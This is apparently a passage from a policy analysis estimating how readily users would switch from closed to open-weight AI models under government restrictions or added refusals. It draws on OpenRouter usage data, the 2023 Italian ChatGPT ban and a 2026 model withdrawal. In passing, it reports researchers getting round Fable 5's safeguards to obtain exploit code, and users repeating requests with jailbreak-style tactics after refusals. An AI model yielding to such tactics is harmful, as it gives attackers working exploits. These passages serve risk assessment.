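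Reflection rates Beam's risk as "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, hacking and loss of control. It gives this rating to models that do not make the threat materially worse than comparable open-weight models already do. A government can use the rating to judge whether releasing Beam made matters worse, but not to judge how Beam compares with the closed service that its users might have left. The standard also loosens over time, since each dangerous open-weight release raises the baseline for the next.

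Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubts that restrictions on American developers would achieve much once capable models are freely available, because malicious users elsewhere could get similar capabilities. He is also uneasy about a few companies controlling the most powerful systems. His first argument is somewhat weaker because the models attackers can download are still several months behind those systems.

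### Why a refusal rate is not a rate of harm

Evaluators deliberately ask dangerous questions, so a refusal rate doesn't measure how often real users ask them. It also doesn't show whether the answers would work. CAISI's biology test measures whether a model answers and in how much detail, but not whether the answer is correct. A model that confidently gives wrong instructions for growing a virus would score as badly as one that gives the right ones.

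Tests of knowledge have the opposite weakness. Reflection gave 13 open-weight models, including Beam, 200 questions about routine laboratory work. All of them scored above 43 percent, whereas the median expert biologist scores below 33 percent. That does not mean someone with no training could use these models to make a virus, because answering questions about laboratory work is much easier than doing it.

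The best way to measure how much a model actually helps people is an uplift trial, which compares the performance of a group given access to the model with that of a group without it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) mentions a trial in which people with a model were about four times as accurate as those without one. But such trials measure only success at a task, and most people who could complete the task would never want to hurt anyone.

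For misuse, the relative harm is the product of two ratios. The first is how often the substitute helps with dangerous requests compared with the original model, and the second is how much damage that help makes possible compared with the original's help. If a closed service helps with 5 percent of dangerous requests, an open-weight model helps with all of them, and the help is equally good, the relative harm is 20. But if the closed model is so much more capable that its help leads to ten times as much damage each time, the relative harm is only 2. These numbers are invented, but the tests so far cannot rule out either result because they measure the first ratio only roughly and provide very little evidence about the second.

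Real cases of misuse might eventually provide better numbers, but they are scarce. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warned against treating this as proof of safety. They were writing about models far less capable than GLM-5.3.

The relative harm should be measured among the people who switch, as with the parents in the infant-seat dispute. If a government restricts Claude, a criminal who already uses an open-weight model because Claude refuses to help will keep using it, so the restriction adds no harm there. Few of the people who would switch are likely to be criminals.

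## How readily do users switch between closed and open-weight models?

The break-even formula also needs a diversion share, which is the fraction of lost use that would move to open-weight AI models if a government restricted closed ones. Most of the evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to hundreds of AI models and publishes how many tokens each one handles. (A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, often a short word or part of a longer one.) Economists have used these figures to study how people choose between models when both kinds are available. This gives a first idea of how close the two kinds are as substitutes, although losing access to closed models is a different situation.

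### Much cheaper, but less popular

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) finds that open-weight models cost about 90 percent less than closed models with the same test scores. Closed models still accounted for most of the tokens on OpenRouter, though almost everyone would have switched if users cared only about price and test scores. The paper's introduction puts the open-weight share "consistently below 30%", but a later section reports that it rose from about 25 percent in January 2025 to 45 percent in August, then fell back to 25 percent by December.

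The paper offers two explanations. The tests may miss differences in quality that users notice, or users may value open-weight models less because of privacy worries, less familiar brands and weaker customer support. The difference would matter if a government restricted closed models. People who had avoided open-weight models out of distrust might find that one worked well enough once they had to try it, while those who had already found one inadequate for their work would be more likely to give up.

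The price difference also depends on the model. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares the cost of running the same tests on several models in July 2026. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 cost 29 percent less than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but was half as fast, while GLM-5.2 cost about 79 percent less than GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone who needs the strongest open-weight model may therefore save much less than 90 percent.

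Demirer and colleagues also estimated a price elasticity of about 1.1, meaning that when a price fell by 1 percent, use rose by about 1.1 percent. The estimate compares companies that host the same open-weight model at different prices, so it does not measure how readily users leave expensive closed models for cheap open ones. Switching hosts is especially easy because the model stays the same. OpenRouter does it automatically for users who let it choose a host, so part of the response to price comes from its software. Switching to a different model because of price is probably less common.

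Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis published a shorter version of the paper in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2026. Its abstract still includes the 90 percent price gap but no longer includes the elasticity.

### What happens when a new model arrives

A new model can take use from existing models or bring new use to the market. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) examines three launches on OpenRouter between January and April 2025. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, dropped immediately, while use of OpenAI's GPT-4o and of two open-weight families, DeepSeek and Llama, hardly changed. Google's cheap and fast Gemini 2.0 Flash soon overtook all the models Fradkin compared it with, but none of them lost use at the time, so it seems to have enlarged the market.

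Claude's users were loyal even when a competitor was cheaper and scored higher on a popular programming test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and scored 60 percent, while Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored 73 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro grew quickly after its launch but did not visibly reduce Claude's use. In a longer run of data, however, Demirer and colleagues saw the growth of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek level off as Gemini 2.5 Pro gained share, which could mean that some switching happened slowly.

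Daily use of OpenRouter rose from around 50 billion to more than 250 billion tokens during the three months Fradkin studied, so new users could have replaced departing ones without any dip in the totals.

How users respond to a launch is also a weak guide to how they would respond to a restriction, because a launch adds an option without taking one away. Companies regularly withdraw old models. *When the Model Retires* (2026), a study of how open-source software copes with these withdrawals, reports that OpenAI gives six months' notice for its generally available models and Anthropic gives 60 days. But these users can usually move to a newer model from the same company. A restriction that also covered the newer model would leave them with a harder choice.

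### Open and closed models as separate groups

The most direct estimate of switching between closed and open-weight models comes from a student paper at New York University's Stern School of Business, *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026). It used 27 weeks of data, from August 2025 to February 2026.

Measuring how people respond to prices requires prices that change, and the price of an individual AI model rarely does. Lisk therefore grouped 53 models into 20 products, each consisting of one company's flagship, mid-range or budget models. A product's average price varies more, although some of that variation only reflects users switching between the models within it. Popularity can also affect price, so Lisk used changes in the number and quality of competing products to isolate the effect of price on use.

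The analysis uses a nested logit, a standard statistical model of how people choose among products. In a plain logit, people who leave one product switch to the others in proportion to their popularity. A nested logit sorts products into groups and allows for a preference for replacements from the same group. The nesting parameter measures the strength of that preference. At 0 the groups make no difference, and as it approaches 1, almost everyone who leaves a product switches to another in the same group.

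Lisk put open-weight models in one group and closed models in the other, and estimated a nesting parameter of 0.78, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.69 to 0.87. When a product became 1 percent more expensive, use of other large products in its group rose by an average of 0.126 percent. For large products in the other group, the increase was only 0.008 percent. Switching was therefore about 15 times stronger within a group than between groups, with an interval of 10 to 49. (The paper's robustness tables put the ratio at 13.4, which leads to the same conclusion.)

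### From the estimates to a diversion share

Lisk does not report diversion shares, but they can be calculated from the estimated nesting parameter (0.78), the open-weight share of observed use (21.3 percent), and the amount of use that takes place off the platform. Nobody observes off-platform use; Lisk assumed that it was half the market.

Suppose the whole market is 100 units of AI use. Then 50 units are off the platform, 10.65 are open-weight use on OpenRouter, and 39.35 are closed. Take a closed product with a fifth of closed use, or 7.87 units, and raise its price slightly. In a nested logit, the share of its lost use that goes to an option outside its group is

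*s* / [1/(1 − σ) − σ*w*/(1 − σ) − *m*]

Here *s* is the market share of the option that gains, σ is the nesting parameter, *w* is the product's share of its own group, and *m* is its share of the whole market. The steps are:

1. The bracket comes to 4.545 − 0.709 − 0.079, or about 3.76.
2. Open-weight models have a market share of 0.1065. Dividing this by 3.76 gives 2.8 percent.
3. Use off the platform has a share of 0.5, which gives 13.3 percent.
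4. The remaining 84 percent goes to other closed models.

A plain logit, with a nesting parameter of 0, would have predicted that about 12 percent go to open-weight models. Across Lisk's confidence interval for the parameter, the prediction ranges from about 2 to 4 percent.

A government is more likely to remove a product than to make it slightly more expensive. The calculation for removals covers closed models as a group. If the models that remain account for a fraction *r* of closed use, the group's weight against the alternatives falls to *r*^(1 − σ) of its former value, where 1 − σ is 0.22. With a tenth left, the group keeps about 60 percent of its weight. With nothing left, the weight is zero, and the lost use splits between open-weight models and the off-platform option in proportion to their sizes, 10.65 to 50.

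| What happens | Lost use that goes to other closed models | To open-weight models | Off the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| One closed product gets slightly dearer | 84% | 3% | 13% |
| The same product disappears | 85% | 3% | 12% |
| Models with 90% of closed use disappear | 68% | 6% | 26% |
| All closed models disappear | None left | 18% | 82% |
| All closed models disappear, with only a third of the market off the platform | None left | 30% | 70% |

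The break-even ratio therefore depends heavily on how broad the restriction is. If it applies to one company, most users switch to another closed model, and the ratio is about 35. If it applies to every closed model, the ratio falls to between 3 and 6.

### How far to trust these numbers

The figures of 18 and 30 percent use none of the estimates of switching from Lisk's study. Once the group of closed models is removed, the nesting parameter drops out of the calculation, and the result depends only on the open-weight share and the assumed size of the market off the platform. If nobody could leave the platform, all the lost use would go to open-weight models.

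Users who go "off the platform" include people who stop using AI, but also people who buy the same Claude model directly from Anthropic or download an open-weight model and run it privately. If a closed model vanished only from OpenRouter, many users could still get it from its developer. If a government restricted closed models everywhere, they couldn't, and some would presumably turn to open-weight models instead. The 82 percent in the table therefore can't be read as people who would go without AI. For a broad restriction, 18 percent is probably too low an estimate of the diversion share, but these data don't show by how much.

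Lisk tested other values for the off-platform share. With a third of the market off the platform, the ratio of within-group to between-group switching was almost the same as with half. At 60 percent, the nesting parameter rose to 0.92 and the ratio jumped to 52. At two-thirds, the parameter exceeded 1, which makes no sense in a nested logit. This is awkward, because most AI use does happen elsewhere. Microsoft's Azure cloud service alone processed 100 trillion tokens in the second quarter of 2025, about as many as OpenRouter did in the whole year. (One could reply that only use which might plausibly have gone through OpenRouter should count. Nobody knows how much that is.)

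The row in which 90 percent of closed use disappears also assumes that the remaining closed models can serve everyone who wants to switch to them, which would mean handling about seven times their former use. Their developers can run out of computing capacity long before that, and so can the developers of open-weight models. Taboga notes that Moonshot AI had to pause new subscriptions after releasing Kimi K3 because it could not serve everyone. Other companies can ease the shortage by hosting an open-weight model once its weights are public, but they need chips too.

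Lisk also chose the groups in advance. People tend to stay within them, but another division might fit the data equally well. If the real divide is between cheap and expensive models, someone using a cheap closed model could switch to an open-weight one quite easily, while someone using the best Claude model could not. The ratio of 15 would then be an average over both kinds of user.

I would rely most on the qualitative finding that few users switch to open-weight models when they lose a single closed product and other closed models are available. The launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet is consistent with this, since it drew its users from an earlier Claude. But even this finding comes from a period that ended in February 2026, and the market has changed a lot since then.

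### The growth of open-weight use in 2026

At the end of 2025, staff of OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz put the open-weight share at about a third of tokens and described roughly 30 percent as the current equilibrium (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025, *State of AI*). By June 2026 the share was 69 percent, according to the investor Tunguz's analysis of OpenRouter data.

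Replacing 21.3 percent with 69 percent in the calculation above, and changing nothing else, raises all the diversion shares. If one closed product disappeared, about 9 percent of its use would move to open-weight models, instead of 3 percent. If all closed models disappeared, 41 percent of their use would move to open-weight models, or 58 percent if only a third of the market is off the platform. These updates are rough because the nesting parameter has probably changed too.

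A second marketplace shows the same trend. Vercel, a company that hosts websites and applications, runs a service that passes requests to AI models. Open-weight models handled 11 percent of the service's tokens in April 2026 and 29 percent in June, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026). Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) gives a record share of 62 percent on August 22.

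Use of closed models kept growing as well, as Taboga points out, which suggests that users did not abandon them in large numbers. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that OpenRouter handled 210 trillion tokens in the week ending November 22. Yicai's longer Chinese-language article compares this with 7.18 trillion in a similar week a year earlier. The three American models among the nine most popular together processed 19 trillion tokens, more than two and a half times what all of OpenRouter had processed in the earlier week. The six Chinese models in the top nine processed 111 trillion.

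So a falling share does not mean that closed models lost users. The open-weight share had fallen earlier, after August 2025, which Demirer and colleagues attribute to popular closed models such as xAI's Grok Code Fast 1. Yet they found no immediate drop in the use of other models when Grok Code Fast 1 came out; it mostly added new use. Calculating a diversion share from the growth of 2026 would require knowing how much of the new open-weight use would otherwise have gone to closed models, and the totals cannot show that.

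There is some evidence that users do switch. On Vercel's service, Google's share of the tokens used by personal assistants fell by more than half in one month in the summer of 2026, while DeepSeek's more than tripled. Most of the share that Google lost went to DeepSeek, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume*. This is hard to reconcile with a strict division between open and closed models. It fits better with users of cheap models switching between the two for a better price, especially for simple, high-volume tasks.

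In July 2026, open-weight models handled 36 percent of Vercel's tokens but accounted for less than 9 percent of spending. On OpenRouter, Anthropic's Claude models still led spending on most kinds of task in November. These figures partly reflect the lower prices of open-weight models, but they also suggest that many customers still pay for closed models when the work is important to them. Those customers might be slower to switch, or they might move to the best open-weight model they could find because they could not do without a model.

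### Who uses OpenRouter?

Demirer and colleagues describe OpenRouter's customers as mainly app developers, many of them at young startups. Programming accounted for nearly half of recent tokens in their data, and role-play and technology for about 15 percent each. Aubakirova and colleagues found that more than half of use came from outside the United States. The figures exclude people who use chatbots such as ChatGPT directly, companies that buy access from a model developer or cloud service, and anyone who runs a model on their own machines.

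Some of these gaps probably make the diversion share look too high, and others too low. OpenRouter offers every model through the same interface, so a programmer can try a different one with very little work. Switching is much harder for a bank that has spent months testing a closed model, negotiating a contract and connecting the model to its own software. Taboga argues that these obstacles protect the large American companies even when an equally good model is free. OpenRouter's data may therefore overstate how readily typical businesses switch. But the data may also understate switching, because they miss people who leave OpenRouter to run an open-weight model privately.

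Azure's records give some idea of what ordinary business customers do. In mid-2025, slightly more than half of firms used only one model in a given month. Most of those that used several still sent more than 90 percent of their tokens to a single model, which Demirer and colleagues interpret as experimentation. Azure mainly offered OpenAI's models at the time, so its records are better evidence of loyalty to one model than of the choice between open and closed models. Fradkin found more mixing in popular OpenRouter apps, but an app has many users, and each may prefer a different model.

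A large share of tokens can also come from a small share of customers. In June 2026, open-weight models handled 29 percent of Vercel's tokens, but only about one in eight of its business customers was running one in a finished product. A few companies that process huge amounts of text can change the total substantially. A million tokens of translation also count the same as a million tokens of hacking.

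### When a closed model refuses

A government can also leave a closed model available but require its developer to refuse more requests. This affects users who make sensitive requests, including a few whose switching would worry a regulator most.

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used two large public collections of chats to check whether users sent another message after the model's first reply. People who ask risky questions tend to leave sooner whatever the answer, so simply comparing refused requests with answered ones would be misleading. Kireyev instead compared nearly identical requests that the same model refused in one conversation and answered in another, which can happen because language models' responses are partly random.

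The data cover 15 AI models, some of which appear in two sets of conversations. Thirteen cases had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of these, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue, and in the other six it had no clear effect. The largest drop was for the original GPT-4 of March 2023, and the drops for its two later versions were smaller, at 13 and then 10 points. For GPT-4o, the drop was 7.6 points in general conversations but only 2.9 points in a sample chosen to include more risky requests. An average may therefore not apply to the people with the most dangerous requests.

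In the risky sample for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 78 percent of the messages that users wrote after a refusal repeated or escalated the request. About 17 percent used jailbreak-style tactics, compared with 5 percent of messages written after the model had complied. Kireyev's measure counts these users as staying because they continued the conversation.

The people in these chats were often enthusiasts or testers trying out free research services, and most of the models are now old. The logs also don't show what people did outside the conversation. Those who left may have gone to an open-weight model, searched the web or dropped the idea, and even those who stayed may have asked another model the same question. Measuring the diversion share after a refusal would require following the same people across services.

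## What did users do when AI services were blocked or withdrawn?

The demand estimates come from a market where users could choose any model, but in a few cases a government or company has blocked or withdrawn an AI service. Italy blocked ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023, and OpenAI has never allowed it in China. Since ChatGPT kept running elsewhere, people in both countries could find ways around the block. In June 2026, Anthropic switched off its two newest models for everyone, so their users had to choose something else or go without.

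### Italy's ChatGPT ban

On March 31, 2023, Italy's data protection authority announced that it was blocking ChatGPT over privacy concerns. The ban began the next day and ended on April 28, after OpenAI responded to the authority's concerns.

In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compared Italian programmers with Austrian and French ones on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They reported that the Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days of Italy's ChatGPT ban, then recovered.

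In that result, "output" means only releases, which are finished versions of a program that others can download. On a typical day, about 2.4 percent of the users published a release, and the ban lowered that rate by about 1.2 percentage points. The drop appeared only among users who listed a company or other organization on their profile, and even their total activity on GitHub did not measurably change.

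The researchers suspected that the Italians had spent those two days looking for a way around the ban. On the first working day, Italian searches about VPNs were 52 points higher on Google's 100-point scale than an estimate based on other European Union countries. The difference faded over the next three days. Overall use of Tor, a free network that hides users' locations, did not change, but that week about 9 percent more people entered it through unlisted "bridges", which are harder to block.

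This is good evidence that some people tried to evade the ban, but it doesn't show how many succeeded. People who searched for a VPN may not have used one, and Kreitmeir and Raschky had no daily data on VPN use.

In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) replaced their earlier main finding with a nearly opposite one. They now used data on more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison countries, and measured whether each person did any productive work on GitHub on a given day. Less experienced users, whose accounts dated from 2017 or later, became about 10 percent more likely to do so in the first two working days. The researchers suggest that ChatGPT had been slowing beginners down with faulty code. Experienced users' overall output did not change, though they resolved fewer reported problems over the first four working days. The researchers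 still found a drop in releases, but moved that result to the appendix, along with the VPN and Tor results.

Holidays in the comparison countries might also explain the 10 percent. In the paper's estimates, less experienced Italians became only about 2 percent more likely to produce something than in the previous week. Most of the effect came from the comparison countries, where the chance fell by about 8 percent. The ban's first working days were in Holy Week, when many Spaniards take time off. Kreitmeir and Raschky checked for seasonal effects using actions that ChatGPT doesn't help with, such as making a private project public. They found none, but few people do such things on any given day, so the check could easily miss a holiday effect.

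### Did Italians switch to another model?

*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) studied the same ban over a longer period, from eight weeks before it began to four weeks after it ended. It compared GitHub users in Italy with those in France and Portugal, 88,022 in all. During the ban, Italians produced 6.4 percent less than the comparison predicted. The newest quarter of users produced 15 percent less, which contradicts the finding that beginners did better without ChatGPT. The longer study period cannot explain the disagreement, because the results were similar for the first week alone.

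They also checked whether Italians had replaced ChatGPT with something else. For general-purpose chatbots, they relied on release dates and concluded that nobody could have switched to another one. Google's Bard did not reach Europe until July 2023, Meta released Llama 2 the same month, and Anthropic's Claude arrived in Europe in May 2024.

ChatGPT did have some alternatives. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which used an OpenAI model, was already open to people who joined a waiting list, and the weights of Meta's first Llama model had leaked in March. But Llama was hard to set up and much weaker than ChatGPT, so few people probably used it as a replacement.

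GitHub Copilot, a paid tool that completes code as a programmer types, was the most practical alternative. It fully supported only some programming languages, so if many Italians had switched to it, their output should have fallen less in those languages. Output fell by 5.2 percent in those languages and by 8.5 percent in the others. Bonabi and colleagues consider these figures similar and see no evidence of substantial switching. The difference is well within the margin of error, but it is in the direction that switching would produce. The test could therefore rule out a large move to Copilot but not a small one.

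Their check on VPNs is weaker. People who evaded the ban would make its effect look smaller than it was, so the researchers repeated the analysis for only the first week, when they thought few Italians had a VPN yet. But according to Kreitmeir and Raschky, interest in VPNs jumped that same week. If many people got around the ban, the 6.4 percent figure understates how much ChatGPT mattered to their work.

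Italy's experience is a poor guide to what would happen today. In April 2023, Italians who wanted a chatbot could evade the ban or go without, but they had almost nothing comparable to switch to. If one service were banned now, users would still have dozens of alternatives, including open-weight models.

### Scientists in countries without ChatGPT

OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in countries including China, Russia and Iran. Early users needed an internet address and a phone number from a permitted country. China's government has also told Chinese technology companies not to offer the service.

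Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, estimated how many scientists used ChatGPT anyway by looking in their writing for words that its early versions overused, such as "delve" and "intricate". The researchers took abstracts written before ChatGPT existed, asked ChatGPT to polish them, and trained a program to tell the two versions apart. They then ran the program on abstracts of preprints, which are papers that scientists post online before journal review. They counted an abstract as a case of use if the program gave a probability above one half that ChatGPT was involved.

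By August 2023, the program detected ChatGPT use in about 22 percent of preprints from China and 11 percent of those from countries with legal access. It wrongly flagged 2 to 4 percent of abstracts written before ChatGPT came out, but no more often for countries without access, so false alarms can't explain the difference.

The comparison was less one-sided in the first ten weeks, when ChatGPT was the only well-known chatbot of its kind. In biology and medicine, use was the same with and without legal access. In the other fields, mostly computing, physics and mathematics, use was about 2 percentage points lower without access, which could be due to chance. Use was probably still low everywhere then, so a 2-point gap might mean the block kept out a good share of potential users.

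Over the full period to March 2024, use in biology and medicine was 7.9 points higher without legal access than with it, and use in the other fields was 2.2 points higher.

Bao and colleagues do not think the block made people use ChatGPT more. Scientists who write in a second language have more reason to want help with their English, and over 80 percent of the preprints from countries without access came from China. Without the block, Chinese use might have been even higher. To test this, the researchers compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language. Use was again similar in the early months, and over the full period it was 2.2 points higher in the countries without access. This makes it less likely that the block had a large effect, but the comparison assumes that scientists in China and, say, South Korea want help with their English equally often.

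The method also has some blind spots:

- It detects help with an abstract, but not with code, data analysis or ideas. Scientists with legal access might use ChatGPT for those tasks more often.
- The polishing instructions used in training may not resemble what scientists actually type.
- Other models could leave similar traces. Baidu's Ernie Bot opened to the Chinese public at the end of August 2023, so some of the later use may be a switch to a legal Chinese model.
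- Scientists may be better than most people at getting around a block, and they have strong reasons to publish in English.

Still, the gap by August 2023 is hard to explain unless many Chinese scientists were evading the block. Bao and colleagues point to an online trade in approved accounts, foreign phone numbers and proxy servers that pass requests along. In the break-even formula, evasion counts as a substitute whose relative harm is close to 1, because people are still using the same model. A block that everyone evades would therefore have little effect on harm. But OpenAI blocked more Chinese traffic from July 2024, after the study period, and China now has strong models of its own, so Chinese scientists have more reason to switch to those models instead of evading the block.

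### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organizations that defend software against attacks.

Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time and applied even to the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a short greeting about once a minute. The requests began failing at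 9:59 p.m., with an error message directing users to Claude Opus 4.8 instead.

*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that legal commentators called this the first use of export controls against access to a running AI model. Earlier controls had covered shipments of chips or transfers of model weights.

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this revealed no special danger. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same attack code. If so, turning off Fable 5 prevented very little harm, and the added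 harm could outweigh the benefit even if only a modest number of users switched to less safe models. But Anthropic was defending its own product. It also describes the model behind Fable 5 as better than any other at finding and exploiting flaws, so the government had reason to worry that someone would find a broader way around the safeguards.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
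| June 12 | The government issues its order, and Anthropic disables both models |
| June 16 | Z.ai announces GLM-5.2 and publishes its weights a day later |
| June 26 | The government lets some US organizations use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | The government lifts the export controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns |

Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, so someone who had used Fable 5 for three days could go back to the Claude model they had used the week before, which cost half as much.

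### Where the use went on OpenRouter

The blog post *Quantitative Analysis* grouped the use of models on OpenRouter by developer for the four weeks around the withdrawal.

| Developer | June 2–8 | June 9–15 | June 16–22 | June 23–29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 25.3% | 22.1% |
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| MiniMax | 12.0% | 15.6% | 11.6% | 11.3% |
| Xiaomi | 12.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 15.1% |
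| Tencent | 13.6% | 13.2% | 11.3% | 10.6% |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.7% | 7.3% |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Z.ai (GLM) | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |

According to the post, GLM took most of the 3.1 percentage points that Anthropic lost after its launch week. That would be a case of people leaving a closed model for an open-weight one with weaker safeguards.

The table has some problems, however. The eight developers' shares add up to almost exactly 100 percent in the first two weeks, although OpenRouter also carries models from xAI, Moonshot AI and many others, and to only 95 percent in the last week. If these eight are treated as the whole market every week, Anthropic's share fell from 20.7 to 18.5 percent, a loss of 2.2 points instead of 3.1.

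The zeros for GLM are also wrong. The post's daily figures show that the older GLM-5.1 was already handling about 63 billion tokens a day in early June. The table seems to count only GLM-5.2. Combining the two models and converting the shares to tokens gives a different picture:

| Trillions of tokens a week | June 2–8 | June 9–15 | June 16–22 | June 23–29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4.6 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 5.6 |
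| GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | about 2.5 | 2.3 |
| OpenAI | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| All of OpenRouter | 24 | 29 | 32 | 32 |

Use of Anthropic's models fell by only about 5 percent after the launch week and stayed more than 20 percent above its level before Fable 5 came out. Use of GLM grew by about 1.9 trillion tokens a week, six times the drop for Anthropic's models, so most of that growth must have come from other developers' users or from new use.

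Even these figures are approximate. The post counts only the text that users send to models, while OpenRouter's official daily dataset adds the text that models write back. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026) puts GLM-5.2 at about 570 billion tokens a day, compared with about 300 billion in the post. Some of that gap could come from differences in what each source counts, and Sacra's figure may also be from a later date.

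### How much did the withdrawal cause?

GLM-5.2 came out four days after Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and cost about a tenth as much. Many people would have tried it even if Fable 5 had still been available, so the main difficulty is separating the effect of the withdrawal from that of the launch.

From Saturday, June 13 to Monday, June 15, Fable 5 was gone and GLM-5.2 had not yet appeared. Use of GLM-5.1 fell on those three days to 42, 36 and 50 billion tokens, from an earlier average of 63 billion a day. It should have risen if losing Fable 5 had pushed many people toward GLM. Part of the drop was probably a weekend lull, but use was still below the earlier average on Monday.

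Use of Z.ai's GLM-5.1 jumped when the company announced GLM-5.2, not when the withdrawal happened. It rose to 231 billion tokens on Tuesday, the day of the announcement, and to 345 billion on Wednesday. By Saturday it had dropped to 31 billion, as users moved to the new model. It is unclear from the post whether people tried the older model themselves or their software chose it automatically.

This is the best evidence in the data, but it covers only three days and one aging model. Some users may have gone back to Opus 4.8 for a few days and looked for an alternative only when a good one appeared. Others may have chosen a different open-weight model. *You Don't Have to Use Fable and Mythos*, by the coding-tool company Kilo, reports that MiniMax's M3 had been the third most popular model among Kilo's OpenRouter users since the news broke. It gives no earlier ranking, so M3 may have been just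 as popular before. MiniMax's overall share rose in the week of the withdrawal but fell back the week after.

A simple calculation also suggests that GLM-5.2's launch could account for most of the drop in Anthropic's market share. By the last week of June, the new model had about 7 percent of the market. If it had taken the same fraction of use from every developer, Anthropic's share would have dropped from 19.1 percent before the launch of Fable 5 to 17.8 percent. The post reports a share of 17.6 percent, and the recalculated figure is 18.5 percent.

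The calculation assumes that Claude users were as willing to try GLM-5.2 as anyone else. But a cheap model probably attracts users of other cheap models more easily, so the launch alone might have taken less share from Anthropic than calculated. MiniMax lost more of its launch-week share than Anthropic did, although nobody had withdrawn any MiniMax models.

The combined share of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already fallen from 55 percent in January to 33 percent in early June. The 69 percent share for open-weight models that Tunguz reported dates from June 2, a week before anyone could use Fable 5. A popular launch can also shift a lot of use between models without any withdrawal. *Quantitative Analysis* cites RAND figures showing that Chinese models' worldwide market share rose from 3 to 13 percent within two months of DeepSeek R1's release in 2025.

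If Fable 5 had stayed available and Anthropic had kept 20.7 percent of all use on OpenRouter, it would have handled about 6.6 trillion tokens in the last week of June, 1 trillion more than it did. That difference is a rough upper limit on the use Anthropic lost because of the withdrawal. Even if all 1 trillion tokens had gone to GLM, they would account for only about half of GLM's growth. The number that moved to GLM is probably much smaller, because OpenAI gained 0.6 trillion tokens a week over the same period and some people may have used AI less. Anthropic's loss could be more than 1 trillion tokens, however, since Fable 5 might have become more popular over time.

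Calculating a diversion share would also require knowing how much people would have used Fable 5 if it had stayed available. At most a third of that use left Anthropic if the figure was 3 trillion tokens a week, but up to two-thirds did if it was 1.5 trillion. The figure can't be worked out from the weekly totals because they combine Fable 5 with Anthropic's other models.

OpenAI's gain is also hard to interpret. It might include former Fable 5 users who wanted another strong closed model. But the government also asked OpenAI to offer its new GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Without that request, OpenAI might have gained more.

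Token counts also exaggerate some shifts. In one comparison the post cites, GLM-5.2 used about 42,000 tokens, Opus 4.8 used 41,000, and GPT-5.5 used 16,000. A customer who moved from GPT-5.5 to GLM-5.2 would appear to be using AI more than twice as much while doing the same work.

All these figures also leave out most of Fable 5's customers. Anthropic sold it through its own subscriptions, and Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* adds that Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services offered it. OpenRouter's users can change models more easily than most customers, so if they did not leave Anthropic in large numbers, the typical business customer probably didn't either.

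Most people who lost Fable 5 in June probably went back to another Claude model, as the demand estimates predict when a single closed product disappears. Some moved to GLM-5.2, which refuses fewer dangerous requests than the American models CAISI tested. The data are too weak to show how many, and they can't show what would have happened if the government had restricted all the strongest closed models at once.

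### Did users come back?

The blog post's weekly shares end on June 29, two days before Fable 5 returned. OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026) lists the ten most used models up to September 15, and none of them is Anthropic's. This doesn't show that Fable 5's users stayed away. Half of the ten are labeled "Flash", a name developers give to faster, cheaper versions for high-volume work. By September, Anthropic had also released Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, which spread its use over more models. OpenRouter warns that its token totals do not measure how many people use a model or how much they spend on it.

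The ranking's top model was OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Luna, so OpenRouter's users had not abandoned closed models in general.

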